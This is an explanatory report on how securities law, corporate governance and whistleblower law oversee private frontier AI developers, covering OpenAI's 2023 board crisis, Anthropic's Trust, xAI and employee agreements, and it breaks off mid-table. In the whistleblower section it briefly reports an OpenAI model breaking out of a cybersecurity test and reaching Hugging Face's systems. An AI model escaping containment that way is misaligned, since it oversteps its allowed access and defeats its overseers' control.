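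On the podcast, she says the same thing to a million people, most of whom own no shares. An investor who listened and bought shares the following week might have a claim, but he would have to persuade a court that the podcast influenced him. The SEC would have to connect an interview on general topics with the sale of securities. That would be easier if the company was raising money that week, and difficult if no one was buying or selling its shares.

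In the third setting, the company gives prospective investors a confidential file with the true results, and they read it before she goes on the podcast, so they know she is lying. They cannot say they relied on her statement, and the SEC would struggle to show it was important to buyers who knew the truth. An outsider who bought shares from a former employee without seeing the file might still have a claim.

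The lie deceives the audiences of both podcasts equally, and it may affect how people vote, whom they work for and what precautions their governments take. But Rule 10b-5 protects people as buyers and sellers of securities. Someone the model later helps to harm would have to rely on another law, such as negligence or consumer protection law. California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also applies whether or not shares are sold.

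### Cases against private companies and their founders

The SEC has used these laws against private companies, though rarely against the most valuable ones. Winship counted four SEC fraud cases against private companies worth at least $1 billion and Silicon Valley start-ups from October 2015 to September 2019. In September 2020 the United States had 238 private companies worth at least $1 billion.

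The best known of the four involved Theranos, a blood-testing company. According to Pollman, its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, told investors the company would have more than $100 million in revenue in 2014, when it had barely $100,000. Theranos ran most of its tests on other manufacturers' machines, and the few it ran on its own devices were unreliable. Two of the AI cases followed the same pattern. Joonko, a recruitment start-up, claimed to use AI to find job candidates for employers, and Nate sold a shopping app that supposedly filled in online orders by itself.

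| Company | Alleged false statement | Sum raised | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theranos | What its blood analyzer could do, and its revenue | Over $700 million | Holmes settled with the SEC in 2018; a jury convicted her of defrauding investors in 2022 |
| Zenefits, HR software | Positive claims about an insurance business that lacked some required licenses | Over $500 million | Settled in 2017; the company paid $450,000 and its former chief executive $510,000 |
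| Joonko | Number of customers, revenue and candidates on its platform | At least $21 million | SEC and prosecutors charged the founder in June 2024; no verdict known |
| Nate | AI completed most purchases, when human workers did | Over $42 million | SEC and prosecutors charged the founder in April 2025; no verdict known |

The AI cases concern exaggerated capability or revenue. No publicly known SEC case accuses a private AI developer of hiding a danger. One reason may be that when founders lie, they usually do so to raise money, and a more impressive product attracts more of it. A lie about danger may also be harder to detect, because outsiders can count a start-up's customers more easily than they can repeat its safety tests.

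Cases in other industries show that a false safety claim can be securities fraud. Winship describes the private plastics maker Lucent Polymers, whose executives promoted a recycled plastic as meeting tough standards for flame resistance. Its technical director admitted in an internal email that the company was being dishonest, and the owners sold the business twice. In 2019 the SEC sued the former chief executive and chief operating officer. The case closely resembles the invented bioweapon claim because it involves a technical safety claim, internal evidence against it, and buyers who paid for the company without knowing about that evidence.

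Boeing is a larger example, though its shares were listed. After a 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in 2018, Boeing said publicly that the plane was as safe as any that had ever flown, although its own review had found a safety problem in the flight control software. In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million and its former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, agreed to pay $1 million, both without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The SEC relied on parts of section 17(a) that also cover private companies and under which it had to prove only carelessness.

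Prosecutors charged Holmes with wire fraud, which covers schemes to obtain money by deception whether or not anyone sells shares. The jury convicted her on four counts concerning investors but acquitted her on those concerning patients, who had paid for the unreliable tests. A second jury convicted her deputy, Ramesh Balwani, of defrauding both investors and patients. The wire fraud law can therefore protect a developer's paying customers, but it would not normally cover bystanders from whom the developer took nothing.

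### The SEC's inquiry into OpenAI

The SEC has reportedly examined OpenAI, one of the largest private developers. Bloomberg's *US SEC Probes Whether OpenAI Investors Were Misled, WSJ Says* (2024) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the agency subpoenaed the company in December 2023, the month after its board briefly removed Altman. The SEC was studying his internal communications and had asked senior OpenAI officials to preserve documents.

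The board had said Altman was not consistently candid with it. A chief executive who misleads his directors may breach his duties to the company, but he commits fraud under Rule 10b-5 only if the deception is connected with a purchase or sale of securities. OpenAI was arranging a sale of existing shares at the time, at a valuation of more than $80 billion, according to Republic World's *SEC investigating whether OpenAI investors were misled*. The SEC could therefore reasonably ask whether the buyers had received an accurate account of the company.

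People familiar with the inquiry told the Journal that the SEC had not identified any specific statement by Altman as misleading, and some called the inquiry a predictable response to what the board had said. The SEC often closes investigations without accusing anyone, according to OODAloop's summary of the Journal's report. There is no publicly known charge from the inquiry, or announcement that it has ended. The inquiry shows that the SEC was willing to investigate a private AI developer, but it is not evidence that OpenAI deceived its investors.

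### Whether investors can protect themselves

Some people would say the small number of cases is no great problem, because private investors are mostly professionals who can inspect a company before they buy, demand board seats and spread their money across many start-ups, knowing that most will fail. Pollman quotes a venture capitalist who backed Theranos as saying he assumed 60 per cent of his start-ups would go out of business. More lawsuits could make insurance more expensive, and courts might mistake an honest failure for a lie. Investors sometimes deal with fraud themselves. After a board review found financial irregularities at HeadSpin, a software start-up, the company dismissed executives and returned cash to its investors.

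The Theranos case partly supports this view. Many venture capital firms declined to invest when Holmes refused to give them details about the technology. But she raised hundreds of millions of dollars from other wealthy investors, which suggests that wealthy investors do not always check carefully. Pollman also points out that professional investors have reasons not to sue. A lawsuit may damage their reputation with other founders, the company may have no money left to pay them, and those with board seats may have missed the fraud themselves. Employees hold much of their wealth in one company's shares and have less power to demand information.

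Winship found that investors rarely sue private companies worth more than $1 billion and have few procedures for doing so, according to The D&O Diary's *Unicorn Companies and Securities Litigation* (2024). When they do sue, they mostly use state law, according to the University of Illinois College of Law's *Winship authors post on suits against private companies brought by shareholders*. Suits may be rare because there is little fraud, because investors settle quietly or because they never discover it.

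Dyck, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Venture Fraud*, collected 614 fraud cases against US start-ups backed by venture capital, including suits that courts had dismissed. Companies whose founders controlled the board were 88 per cent more likely to commit fraud than those where investors controlled it or shared control. Fraud was also more common among companies that had first raised money when valuations were high. Founders accused of fraud later started about as many new venture-backed companies as similar founders who had not been accused, so other investors did not seem to punish them.

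These results weaken the claim that private markets police themselves, but applying them to frontier developers requires some care. The cases include unproven allegations, and the typical company had raised about $47 million when the alleged fraud came to light. OpenAI's investors have far more at stake and can afford far better checks. But AI developers have been raising money at very high valuations, often from investors competing for a place in the round, and fraud was more common in the study under those conditions.

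The case for leaving investors to protect themselves is weakest when a lie hides a danger to other people. Investors who know about a failed biological test can protect themselves by asking for a lower price, but the public is no safer. The extra SEC enforcement that Pollman wants would help only if the agency knew which companies to investigate. Winship doubts it would, because a private company publishes no regular reports and has no share price whose sudden fall might alert an investigator. The SEC would probably have to hear about the failed test from someone inside the company.

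## Who oversees the leaders of a private developer

A chief executive answers first to the board of directors, which can ask for a failed test result in private and dismiss anyone who hides it. At a private developer, hardly anyone outside the company can do either. Safety therefore depends a good deal on what the directors are required to ask for and on who chooses them.

### The duty to monitor and the right to inspect

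OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware law sets their directors' duties even though both have their headquarters in California. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious problems to the board, and must not knowingly ignore warning signs. Lawyers call this the *Caremark* duty, after a 1996 case about a health care company. Shareholders seldom win *Caremark* claims because they have to show bad faith, and a clumsy reporting system or a slow response is not enough to show it.

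Directors of private companies, like those of public companies, have a duty of oversight. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a suit to proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, a privately held ice cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The complaint alleged that the board had no committee on food safety, no regular discussion of it and no rule requiring managers to report problems, even though managers had received several positive tests for listeria. The court reasoned that food safety was so central to an ice cream company that a board that made no effort to monitor it could have acted in bad faith.

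A shareholder could make a similar argument about a frontier developer whose board never asked for the results of dangerous-capability tests. The argument would be strongest if the developer had also broken a safety law, because courts are reluctant to blame directors for ordinary business risks. Directors would be much less likely to be held liable if they had read the results and lawfully released the model anyway. Because the shareholder sues on the company's behalf, any damages would normally go to the company, not to people the model had harmed.

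Shareholders usually need documents before they can bring such a case. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets them inspect company records for a proper purpose, often to investigate suspected wrongdoing, according to the law firm Kennedys' *SB 21 Narrows Scope but with a Caveat*. An opinion published by the Delaware Courts describes a shareholder named Woods who wanted to value her shares and find out whether poor oversight explained the company's weak performance. The company gave her a list of shareholders, its bylaws and a summary of directors' fees, but refused the rest, so she sued.

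Delaware judges had gradually extended this right from board minutes to emails and text messages, as the law firm Cooley (2025) explains. The state legislature reversed much of that in March 2025. Shareholders can now normally see only certain formal documents, including the company's charter and bylaws, recent minutes of shareholder meetings, and the minutes and materials of the board and its committees (Mayer Brown, 2025).

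Suppose engineers email the chief executive that a model has failed a test, and a week later she gives the board slides that leave out the failure. A shareholder can ordinarily get the slides but not the email, so he sees the same misleading account as the directors. According to a synopsis of the act published by Plural Policy, to get the email he must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that this specific record is necessary, which is difficult if he does not know it exists. A court can also order further records if the company lacks some of the formal ones, such as board minutes, but a well-run company will have them.

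Inspection would not necessarily inform the public either. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), courts before the change generally let companies put reasonable limits on how shareholders used the records and whom they showed them to. Companies still have good reason to ask for such limits.

### How OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and lost

OpenAI was founded in 2015 as a nonprofit, which has no shareholders. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm to raise money, but the nonprofit's board kept control of both. According to OpenAI (2023), most of the directors were independent and held no shares in OpenAI, and their duty was to the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". Investors such as Microsoft could not vote the directors out, so on paper the board was better placed than most to put safety before profit.

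On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him and the company's president, Greg Brockman, from the board. The four were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. OpenAI announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board's work, but it gave no examples.

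Brockman resigned in protest, and Mira Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive, tried to bring Altman back (Fortune, 2023). Microsoft offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who followed him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many of them also stood to make money from a share sale that OpenAI was arranging.

The board agreed to rehire Altman as chief executive on 21 November, four days after dismissing him. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him, Sutskever, Toner and McCauley, lost their board seats. The fourth, D'Angelo, stayed. The new members were Bret Taylor, a software executive who became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman and Taylor told staff that Microsoft, the company's largest investor, would have a non-voting observer on the new board.

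### The review that OpenAI summarized

Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that Altman would rejoin the board. It also published a summary of the findings but not the report itself, as OODA Loop (2024) noted.

Much of the summary supported Altman's side. According to OpenAI, WilmerHale found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development, finances or statements to investors. It also found that the directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond to them.

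But WilmerHale also found that the 17 November announcement had accurately stated the board's reasons, and that the directors had acted within their broad discretion. It concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", which leaves open whether it could have justified removal. The summary does not include the incidents that led the directors to lose trust in him, or any finding on whether he had misled them.

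The full report might answer those questions. Taylor and Summers had joined the board as part of the settlement that returned Altman to his job, so they had an interest in preserving it. This does not show that they slanted the summary, but outsiders had to trust them about what it left out. In March 2024, Good Morning America's *Sam Altman to remain as CEO of OpenAI, rejoin board* (2024) still called his removal "unexplained".

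On a podcast in May 2024, Toner said Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes on several occasions, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Taylor replied that the review had found no safety concern behind the dismissal. In the biography *The Optimist* (2025), the journalist Keach Hagey reported that Altman had told directors an internal safety board had approved three new features of GPT-4, when it had approved only one.

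If these accounts are right, trust and safety are harder to separate than they appear in OpenAI's summary. Directors who don't test a model themselves have to rely on what managers tell them about the tests, so they may be unable to oversee a product's safety even when they have no complaint about the product.

### What came out in *Musk v. OpenAI*

Much of the sworn evidence about the dismissal came from a lawsuit that Elon Musk brought against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024. Musk, who had helped found OpenAI and given it $38 million, alleged that they "stole a charity" by turning it towards profit. Among other remedies, he asked the court to remove both men from their posts and undo OpenAI's restructuring. The trial began in Oakland, California, in April 2026, and Musk's lawyers called former directors and executives to challenge Altman's honesty.

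Toner testified by video that the directors had acted on "a pattern of behavior" concerning Altman's honesty and candor and his resistance to the board's oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Murati, also on video, said that Altman had "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*).

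Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo to the board in 2023 accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he had said under oath before the trial that this was his view at the time, and that the independent directors had asked him for supporting screenshots. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he had been collecting evidence for about a year, while Bloomberg Government says only that he had been thinking about his concerns for that long.

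Altman denied the accusation under oath, saying "I was not trying to deceive the board," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He spoke of misunderstandings, criticized how the board had removed him, and said he was unaware of some of the specific accusations.

| Accusation | Basis | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Altman lacked candor and resisted the board's oversight (Toner) | Sworn testimony | Altman, under oath: he was not trying to deceive the board |
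| Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying" (Sutskever) | 2023 memo, which its author confirmed under oath | Altman, under oath: he is "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" |
| Altman undermined Murati and was not always truthful (Murati) | Sworn testimony | Altman, under oath: he disagreed with testimony that he was dishonest |
| Altman misinformed the board about safety processes (Toner) | Podcast interview, not under oath | Taylor: the review found no safety concern behind the dismissal |
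| Altman and Brockman "stole a charity" (Musk) | Allegation in a lawsuit; the jury did not decide it | OpenAI: the mission is unchanged and the nonprofit is still in charge |

Testimony under oath is better evidence than a podcast, because a witness who lies risks prosecution and the other side can cross-examine her. Sutskever's testimony shows that he wrote the memo and believed it, but he said in his deposition that most of the screenshots came from Murati, so much of what he knew was second-hand. Murati's evidence is more direct because she was describing her own dealings with Altman. Three former colleagues with different roles gave broadly similar accounts, which is hard to dismiss as a misunderstanding with one of them. But they had worked closely together and did not form their views independently.

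*Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that on 18 May 2026 the jury took about 90 minutes to find that Musk had sued too late. Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* explains that he had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, and the jury found that he had known of the conduct he was suing over by 2021. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the case. OpenAI's lawyer called the suit "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". Musk said he would appeal.

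The jury therefore never reached the central claims, as Michigan Public (2026) noted. Nobody had asked it to decide whether Altman misled his directors in 2023, so the verdict is not evidence either way on that accusation.

The trial put hundreds of pages of private messages and notes on the public record, including Brockman's diaries. That happened because Elon Musk, a very rich former donor to OpenAI who now owned a competitor, was willing to pay for years of litigation. An ordinary ChatGPT user could not have forced anyone to testify about why the board had lost confidence in Altman.

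### Why the dismissal did not last

OpenAI's directors had a clear legal right to dismiss Altman, as WilmerHale confirmed, but they could not run the company afterwards without its staff. Some people blame the directors' tactics and think a better-prepared board would have succeeded. The directors gave the public no examples, did not warn important partners and chose an interim chief executive who wanted Altman back.

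Others think any board would have lost. Employees held shares whose value depended on the company staying together, and Microsoft, which supplied much of OpenAI's money and computing power, was ready to hire them. Sutskever's testimony supports this view. According to Ortutay and O'Brien, he testified that he signed the letter supporting Altman's return to try to keep the company from being destroyed. He did not say he had changed his mind about Altman's honesty.

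Both explanations are probably partly true. Publishing the memo on the first day might have made some employees hesitate, but they would still have had financial reasons to want Altman back. The size of the revolt does not show that the directors were wrong about him, because most of the staff had not seen the evidence and were instead judging whether OpenAI could survive without him.

A listed company could have given equally vague reasons and withheld the law firm's report, so a stock market listing would not have solved all of these problems.

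### What a public benefit corporation must do

OpenAI's for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, and Anthropic has been one since its founding in 2021. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* lets the directors of such a company decide how to balance shareholders' returns against the other interests they must consider.

A director who is informed and has no conflict of interest satisfies the duty unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" the decision. Directors could spend an extra $500 million on safety tests, or decide that a competitor's progress justified skipping them, and either decision might well be lawful.

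At least every two years, the company must send its shareholders a statement on the public benefit and on the interests of the people it affects. The statement must include the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company has done. The company does not have to publish the statement unless its charter or bylaws require it. The board chooses the standards, so a developer could measure its progress by how many people use its products and not mention dangerous-capability tests.

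Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. At a private company, those suing must together own at least 2 per cent of the shares, which would be worth about $17 billion at OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion. At a listed company, they need 2 per cent or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less, so many more people could sue if a company went public. Members of the public would still have no claim under this law, because under its terms directors owe them no duty on account of the public benefit.

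### OpenAI's promises to two attorneys general

OpenAI's original restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's control of the company. Because attorneys general supervise charities, the plan needed the cooperation of Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, and Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Jennings and Bonta pressed OpenAI to change the plan. In October 2025 Jennings said she did not object to the new version, and Bonta told Fortune (2025) that he would not oppose it in court.

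The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held only about 26 per cent of the new company, according to San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*. But its Class N shares let its board appoint and remove the company's directors. Under OpenAI's 2025 memorandum with the California Attorney General, the company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or issue shares that would dilute this control.

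OpenAI agreed that its directors may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when making decisions about safety and security. This rule is stricter than ordinary public benefit corporation law. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) describes the rule as the most important of the 20 concessions it counts. The statement calls the resulting plan a substantial improvement on the first, but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable purpose.

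The OpenAI Foundation's board has a Safety and Security Committee that reviews how the company develops and releases its models. The committee can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's risk thresholds. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and receive its papers. He is one of the few people outside the company's management who both have a right to safety information and share the power to act on it.

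Because the committee belongs to the nonprofit, it is more independent of the company, but shareholders may be unable to inspect its records. Shareholders of the for-profit company have a right to inspect that company's board and committee papers, but the nonprofit has no shareholders. Unless the committee's papers also go to the company's board, they would probably fall outside an ordinary section 220 request.

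Critics doubt that the Foundation will use its powers. One of them, Weissman, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that its control was "illusory", saying there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The November 2023 dismissal is some evidence against his view, though its reversal supports him. The Foundation is also largely supervising itself if the same people sit on both boards, and at the start every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI promised that within a year at least one more director would serve only on the Foundation's board.

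The attorneys general are a more independent check. Senior company officials must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and the Foundation must give the office 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or mission. A San Francisco court would settle disputes over the agreement. But the office's main expertise is in charities, and the clause that lets it hire experts at OpenAI's expense covers major transactions, not safety tests. The Foundation's board may decide to give up the Class N shares.

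OpenAI promised to publish a report on progress towards its mission at least once a year, which is more than Delaware law requires. It did not promise to publish the safety committee's decisions, so neither agreement would require the company to tell the public if the committee stopped a release or allowed one over the objections of OpenAI's own testers.

### Anthropic's Trust before the listing

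Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023, two months before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. The first five trustees came from fields such as AI safety, national security and global development. They owned no shares and would choose their own successors.

The Trust received a special class of Anthropic shares that at first let it elect one of five directors. The number it could elect was to grow as time passed and Anthropic raised more money, reaching a majority within four years. It made its first appointment, the software executive Jay Kreps, in May 2024, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, followed a year later. Its appointees became a majority in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined the board. Anthropic was still private at that time.

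When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause training in February 2026, the Trust's appointees were not yet a majority of the board. Under the policy then in force, the board had to approve changes after consulting the Trust, but the trustees had no veto. Nothing public shows whether they supported the change, though they may have had good reasons to. Although the Trust was meant to protect the company's mission, it did not have to explain publicly its view on the removal of a central safety commitment.

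From October 2024, Anthropic's policy required management to share its main decisions about dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and the reports behind them, with the board and the Trust. The trustees could not block a release themselves, so they would have had to persuade the directors or replace the ones they had appointed. OpenAI's safety committee has more direct power over releases.

A large enough majority of shareholders could also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic described this as a safeguard in case the experiment went wrong, which is reasonable for an untried arrangement. But its public description did not give the majority required, so outsiders could not judge how easily investors could override the Trust. The Trust has not faced anything like OpenAI's staff revolt. Anthropic's employees, like OpenAI's, own valuable shares, and they might resist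 the removal of a popular chief executive for the same reasons.

### xAI without a separate overseer

xAI had neither a trust nor a controlling nonprofit. Musk founded it in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of the form, and controlled it himself. No independent body with a safety mission was publicly known to have the power to remove him or stop a release.

Citing Nevada corporate records, CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had dropped its status as a benefit corporation by 9 May 2024. xAI had not announced the change. Musk had sued OpenAI a few months before the change, accusing it of abandoning a public mission for profit.

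Losing the status probably made little practical difference to oversight, since Musk controlled the company both before and after. But it shows how weak the status is when no one outside the company can defend it. xAI needed only its owners' agreement to drop it, and the press took more than a year to notice. OpenAI would need the Foundation's approval to abandon its mission, and would have to notify California.

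| Developer while private | Who was entitled to safety information | Who could act on it | What the public was promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, since October 2025 | Company directors and the chair of the Foundation's safety committee | The committee can halt a release; the Foundation can replace directors | A yearly report on progress towards the mission |
| Anthropic, 2023 to November 2026 | Directors and the trustees | Directors; the Trust could replace those it had appointed | Safety policies and model reports that Anthropic chose to publish |
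| xAI, 2023 to its purchase by SpaceX | Directors | Musk and the board he controlled | No report from an independent overseer |

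## What employees of a private developer may reveal

The employees who run a safety test are usually the first to know that it failed. If managers leave the failure out of the board papers, those employees may be the only people who can correct the omission. The public also depends more on staff at a private developer than at a publicly traded one, because there are no SEC reports to compare with the company's statements.

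### How contracts and unsold shares keep staff quiet

Most technology companies make employees sign a confidentiality agreement, which forbids them to reveal what they learn at work. Some also use a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids criticism of the company even if it reveals nothing secret. An engineer who has signed only a confidentiality agreement can leave and say that her old employer is careless about safety, as long as she gives no inside details, but a non-disparagement agreement would forbid that criticism too.

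Shares add to the pressure to stay silent, particularly at a private company. Someone who leaves a listed company can usually sell her vested shares (those she has already earned) on the exchange, and then the company can no longer threaten to take them. A former employee of a private developer often has to wait for a sale that the company organizes, and the company decides who may take part. Her old employer may control most of her wealth for years.

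### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024 the news site Vox described the agreement OpenAI gave to departing employees. According to the passage quoted in Willison (2024), it forbade them to criticize the company for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all their vested equity. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the employees had seven days to decide.

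The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million of equity at risk by refusing to sign, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

Altman replied, in a statement reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He said the provision should never have been in the documents and that he had not known about it. Vox then reported that he had signed papers in April 2023 that gave OpenAI broad power to cancel former employees' equity or stop them selling it. His signature does not prove that he knew, since chief executives sign many documents without studying every clause, but it does show that the power was part of how OpenAI had set up its equity and not just a mistake in an exit form.

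OpenAI never took anyone's equity, but this is also not very reassuring, because the people the threat worked best on would have signed, kept quiet, and kept their equity.

On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. It also released most of them from their non-disparagement terms, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). The main exception was agreements in which OpenAI had also promised not to disparage the employee. Former employees still depended on OpenAI to let them sell their units. In June, CNBC reported that in at least two share sales the company had let former employees sell up to $2 million and current employees up to $10 million, and that it now promised both groups the same limit.

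OpenAI changed its policy within a week of the Vox article, without any court or regulator ordering it to.

### The "right to warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI, and the four who still worked there signed anonymously.

The 2024 open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" argued that AI companies had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight and only weak duties to share what they knew about risks. It said employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the companies themselves. It added that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help much, because they focused on illegal conduct and many of the risks were not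 yet regulated.

The letter's signatories asked companies to stop using agreements that forbade criticism about risk, and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested equity. They also asked for an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organization, and for a culture that allowed open criticism as long as employees protected trade secrets. Their most contentious request was that companies not retaliate against employees who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed. They accepted that once an adequate anonymous process existed, employees should use it first.

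OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was crucial and that it already had an anonymous hotline. A company-run hotline meets only part of the request, because the signatories also wanted a way to reach people the company did not control.

### The complaint to the SEC

Some OpenAI whistleblowers also filed a complaint with the SEC. In a letter of 1 July 2024, they asked its chairman, Gary Gensler, to enforce the agency's rules against agreements that discourage people from contacting regulators, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. WhatJobs' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File SEC Complaint Over Safety Risks* reports that they alleged OpenAI had made employees give up their right to whistleblower awards and get the company's consent before disclosing information to federal authorities.

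OpenAI said that its whistleblower policy safeguarded employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit process. OpenAI's statement did not directly answer the allegations about awards and consent. On 1 August, Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to Altman that the agreements might be stifling disclosures to regulators (Grassley, 2024).

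The SEC has not publicly charged, penalized or cleared OpenAI over the agreements, so outsiders cannot tell whether the agency investigated and found nothing or did not pursue the complaint.

### What the SEC's whistleblower rule covers

The complaint relied on Rule 21F-17, which the SEC adopted in 2011. The rule forbids anyone from impeding a person's communication with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. Like Rule 10b-5, it applies to private companies.

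The SEC (2023) enforced its whistleblower protection rule against Monolith Resources, a private energy and technology company in Nebraska. Monolith's separation agreements let departing staff file complaints with government agencies and take part in investigations, but required them to give up any money they might receive for doing so. The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of what it collects in its larger cases, and it found that the waiver removed an important incentive to come forward. Monolith agreed to pay $225,000 without admitting or denying the findings.

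Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Sanctions Privately Held Company for Violating Whistleblower Protection Rule* says that 22 former employees had signed Monolith's agreements, so the penalty came to about $10,000 per signer. If the whistleblowers described OpenAI's agreements accurately, they went further than Monolith's because they also required the company's consent. A similar penalty would hardly matter to OpenAI, though the SEC can ask for more. In the same month as the Monolith case, the investment firm D. E. Shaw agreed to pay $10 million over its restrictions on staff.

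The rule removes a contractual obstacle, but it does not let an employee sue if her company fires her. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gives her that right, even at a private company. The Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that this protection applies only to people who have reported to the SEC, so an employee who told only her manager before the company fired her cannot use it.

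Both protections concern possible securities violations, but an AI system can be dangerous even if no one has deceived an investor. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of a cybersecurity test in 2026 and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They write that if an employee had foreseen this and warned the government, it is unclear whether any existing law would have protected her.

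### Sarbanes-Oxley, SB 53 and the federal bill

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees who report suspected fraud to a manager, a federal agency or Congress, but mainly at companies that have registered shares or must file reports with the SEC. Anthropic's staff gained this protection when the company listed, and xAI's staff have it through SpaceX, but OpenAI's staff generally do not. The Supreme Court extended the Act to some employees of private contractors in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), a case about firms that managed mutual funds. Lower courts have generally not applied it to every private company that does business with a listed one.

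California's SB 53, a frontier AI safety law that took effect in January 2026, protects staff at both private and publicly traded companies. Employees may report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law's safety rules. They may report it to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The developer may not use a contract to prevent these reports.

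The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It protects only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which excludes contractors and most other staff. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes this narrow eligibility to late amendments.

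Grassley's proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover all current and former employees and independent contractors. It would protect them when they report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of federal law involving AI, a security weakness that could let someone steal an advanced system, or a failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. A similar standard already protects federal employees and does not require the danger to be catastrophic.

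Under the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, a worker who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department, and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. If she won, she could get her job back, twice her lost pay and other compensation. No employment contract could waive these rights or force her into private arbitration first.

Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to get it through the Senate by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In June he and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the proposal's best chance of a vote.

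A separate proposal in the House could affect California's protections. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* describes a draft that had its own whistleblower provisions but would override state laws on model development for three years. Its sponsors later split it into several bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that, according to one sponsor's office, federal rules would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. If the federal bill protected fewer people than SB 53, some of California's safety testers could be worse off.

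### An engineer with a hidden test result

Suppose an engineer in California works for the invented developer whose model gave testers usable help towards a biological weapon. The company showed its investors the results in a confidential file but publicly announced that the model had passed. The engineer has read both the file and the announcement.

| Whom she tells | Protection today | Main weakness | Would the federal bill protect her? |
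|---|---|---|---|
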